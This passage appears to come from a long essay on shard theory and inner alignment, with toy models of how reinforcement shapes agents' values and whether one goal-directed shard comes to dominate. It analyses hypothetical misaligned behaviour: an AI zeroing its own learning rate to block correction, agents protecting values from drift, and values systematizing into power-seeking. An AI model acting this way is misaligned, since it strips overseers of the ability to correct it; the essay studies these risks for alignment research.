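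The example depends on the agent getting no reward until the 300th action. If every ten correct actions earned a reward, even an agent with a 50% chance at each step would complete the first ten about once in a thousand attempts, and training could build from there. Turner's point about exploration is therefore strong for rewards that require long sequences of correct actions, but weak for nearby shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job.

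Developers also select among models when they choose which training run to keep. LawrenceC suggests that if they stop a run when a second measure looks good, they are in effect selecting for the sum of the two measures. Turner denies that this resembles training on the sum, because no gradient flows from the second measure. Choosing the best of a dozen runs also provides little selection, about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12), or less than four halvings of the possibilities.

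LawrenceC's objection leaves out agents that score well on many tasks by pursuing a different goal in each. An agent that seeks doors in mazes and rhymes in sonnets can score as well as one that represents reward, so selection alone does not favor either. But Turner grants that the reinforcement mechanism might favor representing reward. A thought about reward could be reinforced on every task, while door-seeking is reinforced only in mazes.

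A small extension of the earlier juice example shows the size of this effect. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a right action that earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one that earns nothing. In each task, two features favor the right action. One is active only in that task, while the other is active in every task and stands for the thought "this would score well". The right action's logit is the sum of the two features' weights, the wrong action's logit is zero, and a softmax converts these into probabilities. All weights start at zero, the step size is 1, and the agent earns one reward on each task in turn. Each reward raises the weights of both active features by one minus the probability of the right action.

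| Tasks rewarded so far | Shared weight | Weight for the latest task | Probability of the right action in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

By the tenth task, the agent's choice depends mostly on the shared thought, and the agent needs to learn little about the task itself. Without the shared thought, each task's weight would be 0.50 after its one reward, and the agent would choose at random in a new task. So the chisel picture can itself predict one general motive, if the agent already has the relevant thought when reinforcement begins.

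In 2022 Turner expected agents to learn about reward too late for this to happen often, but he had in mind something like a robot that starts out knowing nothing. Language models learn the concept of reward from text before any reinforcement learning, and in 2025 Turner conceded that training may well strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that training will not spontaneously produce models that pursue reward for its own sake. In the discussion with LawrenceC, he gave a 2–5% chance that agents end up basing their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, and about 60% that they care about reward at least somewhat. The second possibility is compatible with shard theory, since reward would be one influence among others.

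The shared thought could be "this is what the user asked for" instead of a thought about reward. It would be active on just as many tasks and would gain weight at the same rate. This is a problem for the third premise, which denies that reinforcement installs any single goal. Even if Turner is right that reward is not the goal, broad training could still install a different one.

### What an accurate reward function is still good for

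Lang reports a defense of outer alignment from Evan Hubinger that doesn't require agents to maximize reward. Hubinger suggests that as AI systems scale up, an outer-aligned reward function should be less susceptible to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for when optimized. Lang adds that many of the framework's problems seem to disappear if developers also keep the agent from caring about the evaluation.

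This defense still holds in the chisel picture. Suppose a person rewards an agent for finding diamonds but can't tell them from cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation. Each mistaken reward strengthens whatever in the agent responds to clear, sparkling stones, even if the agent never thinks about reward. A more capable agent will probably reach more situations where the person makes mistakes.

Turner accepts that the rewards an agent actually receives matter, but denies that the reward function also has to be right about situations that never come up. He expects accuracy to matter most early and midway through training, while people can still judge the agent's behavior fairly well. He argues that a superintelligent AI could set its own learning rate to zero if it did not want to change, and the reward would then have no effect. This seems right about a system that already controls its training,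 but it doesn't help if rewards went wrong before the system reached that point.

Hubinger himself has said that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was presuming only one way to build an aligned model, by finding an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. LawrenceC still finds the division useful because it lets some researchers work on making human feedback reliable on average while others study how to prevent inner misalignment. LawrenceC also thinks a perfect reward function may be unnecessary if the overseer stays smarter than the agent as the agent improves.

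### Behavior in new situations

Someone who stops using the word "objective" still has to predict what a system will do in situations its training did not include. If the system has one objective, a forecaster can predict much of its behavior from that objective and what the system can do. If it has many contextual influences, the forecaster needs to know which will be active and how strong each one is. That was easy for the juice-seeking agent, which had four weights, but nobody can do it for a large network. In this respect, losing the single objective makes prediction harder.

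Turner expects an agent with many values to prefer plans that satisfy several of them reasonably well. An AI that cared about both people and paperclips would then protect people and make paperclips. He admits that this assumes a lot about how values combine.

Belrose and Pope are more optimistic because trained networks usually generalize well. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems and generalized to problems it had not seen. Networks that fit their training data but generalize badly also exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by deliberately training classifiers to fail on new data. These classifiers fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the rest. Many of them lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new cases right.

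These results are good evidence against the idea that training picks at random from all the networks that fit the data. They are less informative about the agent that learned in mazes with red doors. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" are both real patterns in its training, and a network that follows either one has generalized well by some standard.

Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data may contain contradictory patterns of goal-directed behavior, and that nobody yet knows which will gain influence in unfamiliar situations. They want researchers to investigate this by studying behavior and training data, without assuming a hidden goal. Researchers can do this at any level of the chain. In the larger maze with its exit at (3, 17), a procedure that heads as far as possible from the origin still ends at (20, 20), whether or not anyone says it has an objective.

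## Do the shards, the planner or the learned credit assignment still have objectives?

The argument against the regress assumes that no objective remains inside the agent once reinforcement has built its many influences. But in Pope and Turner's example of a baby, an objective could remain in three places. The baby has a planner, which settles on one plan at a time. Each of its shards pushes fairly reliably in some direction, which looks like having a small goal. And the process that decides which computations to strengthen may itself improve with experience.

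### How the planner combines bids

Shard theorists have not settled how the planner turns bids into a choice. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which extends to whole plans the addition that Lang describes for single actions:

score of plan p in context c = sum over shards i of aᵢ(c) × bᵢ(p)

Here bᵢ(p) is shard i's bid for the plan, which is negative if the shard pushes against it, and aᵢ(c) is how active the shard is in that context. Suppose an agent has a juice shard and a friendship shard like the one in CHAI's summary. When the agent is thirsty at home, the juice shard has a weight of 0.8 and the friendship shard 0.2. When a friend has just sent a message, the juice shard has a weight of 0.3 and the friendship shard 0.7.

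| Plan | Juice bid | Friendship bid | Score when thirsty | Score after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get juice from the kitchen | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Visit the friend | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Take juice to the friend | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When the agent is thirsty, the kitchen plan scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. After the message, the visit wins instead, although neither shard has changed its bids. With equal weights, taking juice to the friend would win with 7 points, against 6 for each of the other plans.

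Someone could call the whole formula a single objective that takes the context as an input. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, an essay from April 2026, proposes a model of this kind, in which a utility function scores a state of the world together with a context. The usual kind of utility function is the special case where the context makes no difference. The essay is partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who holds that it makes no difference whether a superintelligence wants one thing or a hundred. The essay accepts this but argues that what matters is whether the values change with context. The example supports that distinction, because if the weights were always 0.5 and 0.5, the agent would care about two things and still have one ranking of plans, which developers could compare with the base objective.

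An agent with a single ranking could also flip, because thirst changes what a drink is worth. A better test is how the agent plans for its own future contexts. Suppose it is thirsty and must commit now to a plan for the evening, knowing that the friend's message will have arrived by then. If it has one ranking that takes context into account, it will commit to the visit, which scores 7.2 in the evening context against 4.4 for the kitchen. If it ranks plans only by the weights active now, it will commit to the kitchen, which scores 8.4 against 4.2 for the visit, and will score the kitchen lower when evening comes.

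Turner gives a human case that resembles the second kind of agent. A man is kind and considerate except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If he starts outside the home and knows this about himself, he will stay away from it and try to lose the tendency. "One objective per context" describes him fairly well, since in one context he works against what he would do in another. But the evening test may not separate the two kinds of agent neatly. Lang notes that predictions about the future can be part of the context that activates a shard, so imagining the message might raise the friendship shard's weight while the agent is still thirsty.

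Whether the planner has an objective under the 2019 definition of an optimizer depends on what it does with the scores. If it lists several plans, scores each and takes the highest, it searches by an explicitly represented standard, so the agent is a mesa-optimizer with a mesa-objective that varies by context. In Lang's version, the network adds up the bids in its last layer and samples an action. An image classifier's last layer also scores every option and turns the scores into probabilities, and Hubinger and colleagues do not count most classifiers as optimizers. By the same reasoning, an agent like Lang's has no mesa-objective, even though the same formula describes its choices.

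### Why some utility function always fits

Every policy maximizes some utility function, so one could object that the distinction is pointless. For any policy, even a vending machine's, one such function assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would take, and 0 to every other history.

The claim is true for every policy only because the function may depend on anything. A function of the plan alone cannot fit the agent in the example, because it would have to rank the kitchen above the visit and the visit above the kitchen. With two plans and ten contexts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice, ignoring ties. A ranking of plans alone can produce only two of them, always choosing one plan or always choosing the other. A ranking that may also depend on the context can produce all 1,024, so knowing that the agent has such a ranking doesn't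 help an observer predict what it will do in the next context. Inner alignment also becomes almost trivial to state, because comparing the constructed function with the base objective only checks whether the agent behaves as the base objective requires.

*AI agents have contextual utility functions* shows how to rewrite any policy as a procedure that picks a utility function based on what the agent observes and then acts on it, with the caveat that the agent need not actually work this way.

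The essay also has a counting argument for expecting contextual values. If a utility function can take two values on each of three states, there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. If it can also depend on which of two contexts the agent is in, there are 2⁶ = 64, and the gap grows rapidly with more states and contexts. Since training starts from random policies, the author infers that trained agents will probably have contextual values, but notes that the count matters only if the policy is sensitive to context. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments for scheming also applies here. Training does not draw functions at random, so counting gives little reason to expect either contextual values or a fixed goal.

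The weighted-bid formula restricts the scores much more than the claim that some utility function fits. In the example, the score for taking juice to the friend equals half the kitchen plan's score plus two-thirds of the visit's score. This gives 4.2 + 2.8 = 7 when the agent is thirsty and 2.2 + 4.8 = 7 after the message. The relation holds in every context, whatever the weights are, because only two shards supply the bids. With 100 plans, 50 contexts and two shards, 200 bids and 100 weights determine all 5,000 scores, whereas an arbitrary contextual utility function could need 5,000 separate numbers.

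A researcher who could read the scores out of a network could test this. If the formula held with a few shards, that would be evidence for the shard picture. If every context gave the same ranking, the agent would have one objective in the ordinary sense. The agent's choices alone would be weaker evidence, because they show only which plan scored highest.

### Steering and being optimized against

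Turner thinks that even a planner that uses bids to compare plans does not aim at high scores. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), he writes, "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." His example is a candy shard made of thousands of small rules. One triggers grabbing candy when it appears in the middle of the visual field. Another makes "obtain candy" a subgoal for the planner when hunger is high, blood sugar is low and candy seems obtainable. A third makes a hungry person salivate on hearing the word "candy".

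Each rule in a candy shard takes in a situation and changes what the person does or thinks next. Turner calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, because the shard need not rank anything. A search for the input that activates the shard most strongly would probably turn up a peculiar stimulus rather than a future with lots of candy.

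The practical difference is how widely the planner searches. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one it has overrated, which is known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and the error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 3 plans is then overrated by about 0.85 points on average, the highest of 100 by about 2.5, and the highest of a million by about 4.9.

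Someone choosing among three research projects who is grumpy while evaluating one of them may choose poorly, but probably not disastrously. An agent that searched every conceivable plan would run a far greater risk. Turner expects a reflective agent that cares about diamonds to predict that such a search would yield fewer diamonds, and so to avoid it. He also argues that the agent would not want to become smarter in a way that made it fool itself, in reply to the worry that getting smarter means considering more options and so brings the curse back.

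This is a good reason to think an agent could have imperfect values without disaster, but a weaker reason to think the planner has no objective. In Turner's own sketch, the planner starts with an empty plan, and a world model proposes five changes to it. The planner adopts the first change whose predicted consequences the diamond shard scores above those of the current plan, then considers more changes until none is an improvement. (The published code instead predicts the consequences of the old plan each time, which must be a slip.) Turner presents the sketch as preliminary and says it leaves a lot out. Still, a planner like this searches over plans and compares them by an explicit number, as the 2019 definition requires, so the diamond shard's score is its mesa-objective while it runs.

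Turner agrees that shards grade plans but denies that the agent looks for plans that maximize the grade. An agent that cared about diamonds would drop a plan if it learned that the plan's grade was undeservedly high, while an agent that cared about the grade would still carry it out. The agents have different objectives, but a critic could compare either one with the base objective.

Pope's account of human values also includes a ranking. In an interview on AXRP, he divides values into two parts. The first is a tendency to think of some plans before others. When asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The second is the ability to compare plans or outcomes and rank them, which he says can also improve a half-formed plan step by step.

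If Pope is right, human planners contain something like a grader, but its ranking alone does not determine the choice. In the juice example with equal weights, an agent that never thought of taking juice to the friend would face a tie between two plans with 6 points each. The ranking alone does not determine the choice of Belrose and Pope's hospital planner either. So someone who knew only the planner's objective could still predict its choices badly.

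The candy rule that sets a subgoal adds a more ordinary kind of objective. While the planner works out how to get candy, it has a definite standard of success, which it drops when the task ends. It might find that the easiest way is to take candy from a child. In a person with other shards, the thought of the child crying would probably activate one that bid against this plan, but only if the planner predicted the crying. The subgoal can therefore fail to match what the person values, even if nothing in the person ranks all outcomes. This is a small version of the mismatch between objectives in the regress.

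### Systems built around a grader

Some AI systems search with an explicit score because their designers built them to. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how well each position will turn out. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. MuZero plans similarly with its learned model. It is hard to deny that these programs have objectives under the 2019 definition. Whether AlphaZero's estimates match its base objective is also a well-defined question, since one can check how often it wins from positions it rates highly.

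The human brain may be another example. Lang describes Steven Byrnes's model, in which one part of the brain generates thoughts and selects them to maximize reward prediction error, or how much better things are going than expected. If the model is right, the system that shard theory set out to describe contains a grader.

A commenter under Lang's post agrees that reinforcement learning can involve graders, but says an agent can have a grader without aiming for a high score from it. In the commenter's example, a chess program uses its score as a tool while the rest of its computation concerns things like putting pressure on the opponent's queen. The commenter adds that an agent usually contains a grader only if its designer put one there. Both points seem right, and the first fits Turner's distinction between an agent that cares about diamonds and one that cares about a score. But they are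 not enough to answer the regress, because a grader that the agent uses only as a tool is still definite enough to compare with the base objective, wherever the grader came from.

Turner has limited one of shard theory's central claims. In a note added in September 2023 to *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. AlphaZero and MuZero are outside that scope. Developers can add a search with an explicit score to a policy trained by reinforcement learning without one, so how far shard theory removes objectives depends partly on engineering decisions.

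### Are shards small agents?

The objection about shards is that each one placing bids may itself be a small agent, with its own utility function that is active only in certain contexts. Dissolving the agent's single objective would then produce many objectives and make the regress worse. A chain of optimizers requires one comparison at each level, but if every agent contained five smaller agents, there would be 5 comparisons at the first level down, 25 at the second and 125 at the third.

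There is some reason to expect shards to become more like agents. Reinforcement strengthens computations that lead to reward, and the same commenter under Lang's post argues that a shard will lead to reward best if it is sensitive to how the agent's choices cause the outcomes that reinforced it. Such a shard would steer by predicted outcomes instead of by habit. If a juice shard bid against a plan because it predicted that the plan would leave the house without juice, it would already look somewhat like a small agent that wants juice.

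Daniel Dennett's condition, that each level of inner agents must be less clever than the one above, helps to answer the objection. Applying it to shards is a reconstruction, since Dennett was not writing about shard theory. Sober's exception for explanations of particular events matters less here, because shard theory tries to explain what it is to value something. Turner says that working on shard theory let him stop seeing himself as a black box that optimizes "some complicated objective" and see his values as pieces of decision-making with a history of reinforcement.

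Turner's candy shard mostly meets Dennett's condition. Its rules compare numbers, such as whether hunger is above 20, and respond to simple triggers, such as hearing a word. None of them requires as much understanding of candy as the person has. The exception is the rule that sets a subgoal, which is useful only if a capable planner can work out how to reach it. Much of the shard's apparent cleverness comes from the planner and the world model they both use, so the planner must meet the condition too. If each shard had its own planner as capable as the whole agent's, the condition would fail and the objection would succeed. In Pope and Turner's account, the shards share one planner and one world model, so the tree of inner agents stops after one step.

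Simple parts can still have goals of some kind, as a thermostat has a target temperature. But Pope and Turner think that most shards do no more search than a thermostat does. If so, those shards have no objective under the 2019 definition. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) distinguishes direct optimization, which works out the best answer each time, from amortized optimization, which does the work during training and stores the result for later use. It classes shards as amortized, the cached behaviors that policy-gradient training naturally produces. On this view, a shard needs an objective only while training shapes it, and that objective belongs to the training process.

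Even where a shard seems to have a goal, the goal may be too loose to exactly match or fail to match what developers intended. Turner lists changes that would leave a person still valuing candy, such as deleting many of the shard's rules, changing how strongly they act, or making the salivation rule respond at a hunger level of 14 instead of 20. Replacing the concept of candy with that of flowers would change the value, and the person would start eating flowers when hungry. So there is a fact about whether a shard is roughly about candy, and developers could ask whether they wanted that, but there may be no fact about which precise candy objective it has. The question of whether a shard's goal matches the intended one still has rough answers, but there are several of them, and they do not lead to further nested objectives.

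### Credit assignment that the agent learns

Pope and Turner remark that people learn smarter credit assignment. The inborn rule may be as crude as Udell's 30-second rule, but someone who falls ill at midnight can work out that the oysters at lunch caused it and come to dislike oysters, not whatever was on their mind at midnight. People may also be able to influence what reward strengthens. Lang lists the claim that an agent can keep its values from drifting by making sure the shards it wants to keep are active just before and during reinforcement.

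If the agent learns how to learn, training may have produced a second learning process inside the first, which sounds like the regress again. The usual question would be what objective the second process has and whether it matches the base objective.

A simple version of learned credit assignment is common in machine learning. In actor-critic methods, a second component, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The training procedure then strengthens an action if it led to a situation that the critic rates higher than the last one:

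credit = reward + critic's value for the new situation − critic's value for the old situation

Suppose an agent in the maze moves from one corner to the next and gets no reward. If the critic rates the first corner at 0.3 and the second at 0.8, the move earns a credit of 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The agent gets credit for this step immediately, whereas the plain rule would strengthen it only after the agent reached the door.

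The critic can be wrong. If every door in training was red, the critic might also rate a red dead end at 0.8, and a move into it from the first corner would receive the same credit of 0.5, although no reward follows. The agent could enter the dead end more and more often until enough visits without reward corrected the critic. Lang points out that errors like this can be harmful or helpful, depending on whether they happen to reflect what the developers really wanted. Either way, the credit that shapes the agent comes partly from the critic's estimates.

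The critic takes in a situation and returns a number. It does not search, so it is not an optimizer under the 2019 definition, although it is a grader. In ordinary actor-critic training, it is part of the training process, and developers can delete it afterwards without changing what the agent does.

Gradient descent improves a quantity by following its slope, but the critic's learning rule does not follow the slope of any quantity. Let V₁ and V₂ be the critic's values for the two corners, and let the second corner lead straight to a door with a reward of 1. Each visit changes V₁ in proportion to V₂ − V₁, and V₂ in proportion to 1 − V₂. If these changes followed the slope of a single quantity, the effect of V₂ on the change in V₁ would equal the effect of V₁ on the change in V₂. The first is 1 and the second is 0, so no such quantity exists. The values still settle at 1, the correct prediction,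 and with small steps the total squared error falls along the way.

So a learned learning process does not need an objective, but it can have one. The person who traces an illness to the oysters considers several explanations and picks the one that best fits the facts. That is a search over options by a standard, and if the brain represents the standard explicitly, the process meets the 2019 definition. The objective concerns only finding causes, but a flaw in it can still matter because what the person blames will affect what they later avoid.

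Learned credit assignment also alters the base optimizer instead of creating a new optimizer below it, because in a brain the training process is inside the agent and keeps running. Pope notes on AXRP that human reward circuitry supervises thinking throughout life, whereas developers of language models typically add a little reinforcement learning only at the end. Someone who learns to credit successes to talent and failures to bad luck will keep habits that the inborn rule would have weakened. This mismatch is between two ways of changing a brain, and it can do harm even if neither has an objective.

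## Does one goal-directed shard come to control the rest during training?

Shard theory can remove the single objective only if an agent's many influences stay separate. LawrenceC's summary lists nine theses of shard theory, and the fifth, that agentic shards will seize power, works against this. An agentic shard pursues a specific goal strategically across many contexts, while other shards may be little more than reflexes. If one agentic shard comes to direct the whole agent, the usual question of inner alignment returns, because people can again compare the agent's goal with the base objective.

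### How one shard could starve another

LawrenceC's example is a person with a candy shard and a health shard. The candy shard activates near sweets. The health shard is also active when the person plans a route, and it steers them away from the sweet shop. The candy shard then rarely activates, so eating candy no longer strengthens it, while the health shard is still strengthened by its own successes. Regularization, which pushes a network toward simpler solutions (for instance by shrinking its weights a little at every training step), may then erode what remains of the candy shard.

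A toy model shows how this could work. At each step a shard gains strength in proportion to how often its context occurs, and loses 1% of the strength it has:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × share − 0.01 × old strength

Here "share" is the fraction of time that the shard's context occurs. The shard's strength stops changing when the gain equals the loss, at 10 times the share. The candy shard settles at a strength of 2.0 if the person is near sweets 20% of the time, and at 0.2 if the health shard cuts that to 2%.

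Suppose the health shard has a strength of 1.0 throughout, because its own context occurs 10% of the time. When the person comes across candy, both shards are active, and a softmax over their strengths gives the probability that the candy shard prevails.

| Steps since avoidance began | Strength of the candy shard | Probability that it prevails near candy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
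| 100 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Settled | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The health shard starts out half as strong as the candy shard, which would usually outweigh it when both are active. The health shard becomes the stronger one after 81 steps because it is active when the person chooses a route and the candy shard is not.

The model does not ensure that the winning shard is the one developers would have chosen. *Value drift threat models* imagines an advanced AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to be exactly aligned with humans. The post argues that this shard does not guarantee safety, because all of the shards had to fit together in a way that once did well on the training metric.

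### What the toy model assumes

The result depends on the candy shard decaying between reinforcements. Without decay, it would still gain 0.002 a step after the person began avoiding sweets, and it would not have weakened by the next encounter. The plain policy-gradient rule has no decay. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks weights at every step, but it also shrinks the weights that the health shard uses. A candy circuit that shares weights with the recognition of ripe fruit would also last longer than one with its own weights.

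A footnote to LawrenceC's summary gives a version without decay, in which the neglected shard keeps the same strength while the agentic one grows. If the candy shard stays at 2.0, it wins 12% of the time when the health shard reaches 4.0 and about 2% of the time when the health shard reaches 6.0. This version requires the health shard to keep gaining strength long after it has begun to win, but the plain policy-gradient rule makes ever smaller updates as an action becomes nearly certain.

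Both versions assume that training rewards avoidance. A person who stays away from the sweet shop gives up the reward for candy, so the health shard needs reward from another source, such as feeling well or being praised. If that reward is too small, training will strengthen visits to the shop instead. Because the walk to the shop comes before the reward, credit assignment can also extend the candy shard to route planning, just as the baby in Pope and Turner's example learned to turn around for juice it could not see. The candy shard would then compete with the health shard when the person chooses a route. The takeover therefore requires that some shards come to influence plans well ahead of time while others do not.

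The takeover is more complete in the model if stronger shards also earn reinforcement more often, which may happen because they control behavior more often. If a shard's gain is proportional to its strength as well as to its share, a candy shard with a 20% share grows by 1% a step, and one with a 2% share shrinks by 0.8% a step until almost nothing is left. Small early advantages would then determine which shards survive.

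### Search that outgrows the heuristics that used it

In *Value Formation*, the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis describes a different route to a single goal, in which a planning procedure that starts with no goal of its own eventually takes control. Ruthenis calls this procedure general-purpose search. It takes in a world model and a problem, stated as target values for some features of the world, and returns the actions that would bring those features as close as possible to their targets. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) had asked why trained machine-learning systems might contain something of this kind.

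Ruthenis's agent begins with a set of shallow heuristics that together earn at least half the available reward. Its environment is too complicated for fixed rules, so training also builds general-purpose search. Ruthenis gives several reasons why training would not point this search at reward. The agent's world model may not contain the concept of reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. The heuristics also contain knowledge that the world model lacks, and a search that ignored them would lose it. Finally, training makes only changes that help right away, and a half-built link between search and reward would not help.

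The heuristics therefore control the search at first. Pain can set the problem a person thinks about, fear can keep them from considering certain plans, and a sudden threat can override an earlier decision. But the search would work better with a model of the heuristics, so training favors a tendency to work out what each one is for. The search can record when a heuristic activates, simulate how it would respond in other situations, and infer what result it usually brings about. As the search learns these results, it can plan for them directly, and the heuristics gradually lose control of it.

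The search then combines the goals it has inferred, a step Ruthenis calls value compilation. For example, a person with a strong aversion to killing may work out that what they really dislike is people dying, and begin trying to reduce deaths directly. They might now be willing to kill a serial killer, which the original aversion would have prevented, because that aversion no longer affects their decisions independently.

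The order of events can affect the outcome. Ruthenis imagines someone who likes looking at spiders and reading about them but has an urge to flee when one is near. If they live where spiders are rare, they may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of them, they may settle on liking spiders from a distance. Had all three tendencies been equally active from the start, they might have ended up neutral about spiders.

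In people, a compiled value can develop its own shard. Ruthenis describes a vain man who liked expensive cars and silk pillows as a child and later decided that he valued signs of high status. As he acts on that decision, rewards that would have strengthened the older shards strengthen the new one, and the older ones may die out, much as in the candy example. But in a model whose weights no longer change, the original heuristics stay as they were. Ruthenis suggests that such a model could notice that it had combined them badly and combine them again.

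In a comment on the essay, a reader who works with shard theory disputed that the heuristics would lose control. The reader expected search to arise through heuristics that used it, and saw no reason why they would later stop directing it. Ruthenis replied that an agent with a single goal could always build whatever heuristics suited its environment, so it would do at least as well as a set of heuristics with no such goal, and better in unfamiliar situations. This shows why such an agent would earn more reward, but not that training can produce one. To argue that it can, Ruthenis relies on the step in which the search infers what the heuristics are for, and he supports that step with an account of which small changes would help, not with an observed training run.

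### Values that absorb other values

In *Value systematization*, AI risk researcher Richard Ngo proposes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples of simpler and broader ones. This requires neither a contest between shards nor a separate search procedure. He compares it to science, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare.

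Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning keeping one's existing values. An AI that valued curiosity, access to more tools and a stock of resources might systematize these into a goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might come to value what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. The second change could be welcome, but both would give the agent a broader goal than any that training had directly rewarded.

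The process can also remove values that do not fit. Suppose an agent has ten values that each take 5 units of memory to represent, and nine of them become special cases of one value that takes 8 units. The remaining value's share of the total rises from 10% (5 of 50 units) to 38% (5 of 13). Ngo points out that if something favors simplicity, dropping the remaining value is now one of the best ways to achieve it. He calls the general process of values becoming narrower "value concretization".

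Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to miss how far motivations can change in this way. In his example, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides honesty matters only for its consequences, and starts lying whenever it is useful. In shard terms, a negotiation has left the honesty shard with almost no power. He is therefore skeptical of arguments that AI risk is very unlikely because AI systems are made of shards.

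A commenter under the post, evidently Ruthenis, had held a similar view but moved away from it. The commenter argues that someone who values several things for their own sake has no reason to replace them with a simple principle that happens to generate them. They might use the principle for quick calculations, but they would check the results against what they cared about. If you want a particular gear to turn once a minute, learning what the whole machine does gives you no reason to want something else. The commenter thinks people drift toward abstract values because they forget which values were only shortcuts.

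Ngo answered that older values are often too vague to keep as they are. A person may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people to one, wrong to push someone in front of it, and morally irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. Such a person has to change something. The commenter thought the person could weigh their values against each other in each case, without adopting a new one.

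The objection is strongest against the idea that an agent would choose to replace its values. It is weaker against gradient descent, which could favor a simpler representation without the agent choosing anything. But the human cases give little support to this second possibility. The commenter notes that people mostly systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, and Ngo grants that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. Ngo, who calls the whole idea speculative, also expects early advanced AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room and more data than a brain does.

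### What happens between reflexes and agents

Ngo has also complained that shard theorists neglect what he considers the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of them. He thinks they overlook it because they are so determined to refute the view of agents as rational maximizers. He would like them to study a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into larger units that become more goal-directed toward the top, an idea he traces to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*.

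Another participant in the thread made the same complaint in more detail. Shard theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another, with little explanation of how the rules become such shards. Researchers already expected AI systems to start as a collection of crude heuristics and end as rational agents, without knowing how that change would happen. On this criticism, shard theory leaves the same change unexplained, but for the shards inside an agent instead of the agent as a whole.

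Turner replied that he was not ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail. He had more to say but burned out before getting past introductory material. He also thought developing the theory was less important until someone had confirmed that real systems form several shards tied to situations, so he turned to experiments. In an earlier exchange, he had agreed that there was a substantial gap.

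The three accounts fill parts of the gap in different ways, but each depends on a step that its author supports mainly by reasoning. LawrenceC, who reports the thesis without fully endorsing it, expects an agent made of shards to behave more like a single agent as it becomes more coherent. He is undecided about whether this would look like a struggle for power or whether the shards would merge and reconcile. The difference affects the final goal. If the health shard took over, its goal would remain and the candy shard's would disappear, while a merger would keep some of each, perhaps as a rule that allows candy on Sundays.

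### What could stop a takeover

Heuristics may survive because they take little time. Suppose that careful search gets 95% of the best possible result but loses 10% to the time it takes, for a net 85%. A heuristic that gets 90% in familiar situations is the better choice there, and search is better only where the heuristic would get less than 85%. Those situations are mostly unfamiliar ones, though, and the concern about inner alignment is about unfamiliar situations.

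Fast heuristics may also survive only as tools for pursuing the overall goal. Ruthenis expects a capable agent to use them in familiar environments and to use goal-directed search for long-term planning and anything new. Ngo similarly notes that utilitarians can rely on habits most of the time. To tell whether a heuristic still has a separate influence, one would have to look at cases where it conflicts with the overall goal. A dieter who reaches for candy anyway still has a candy shard in the sense that matters to the argument about nested objectives.

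Reinforcement in varied contexts could preserve weaker shards. A person can avoid sweet shops, but a language model usually trains on tasks its developers choose. Suppose that half of the candy shard's contexts come from tasks the agent can't avoid, and the health shard cuts the other half by 90%. The candy shard's share of contexts falls from 20% to 11%, and it settles at 1.1 instead of 0.2, still slightly ahead of the health shard. An agent that works for days on one task has more control over the situations it meets, so this protection may weaken as tasks get longer.

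Wide variety protects narrow shards from starvation, but it also favors general ones. In the toy model, a shard's strength depends on how often its context occurs, so a shard that is active in every task settles at 10, five times the original strength of the candy shard. It would gain control without steering the agent away from anything, much as the thought "this would score well" did in the earlier ten-task example.

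Some shards might block changes to the agent's values. Ruthenis gives the example of a veto on any line of thought that ends with hating one's friends. He expects heuristics that can interfere with deliberation to have an advantage over those that can't, so the final goal might reflect them more than their original strength would suggest.

An agent may not need such elaborate machinery to protect its established shards. The forum post *peligrietzer's shortform* considers someone who tries ketamine before studying mathematics and finds it rewarding. The experience strengthens a new, weak shard, but it also teaches the person what the habit would lead to, which an established shard opposes. Because reinforcement is gradual, one good experience may not be enough for the new shard to have any effect. This protects whichever shards are already strong, so it would help to preserve a mixture early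 in training but would protect the dominant shard after a takeover.

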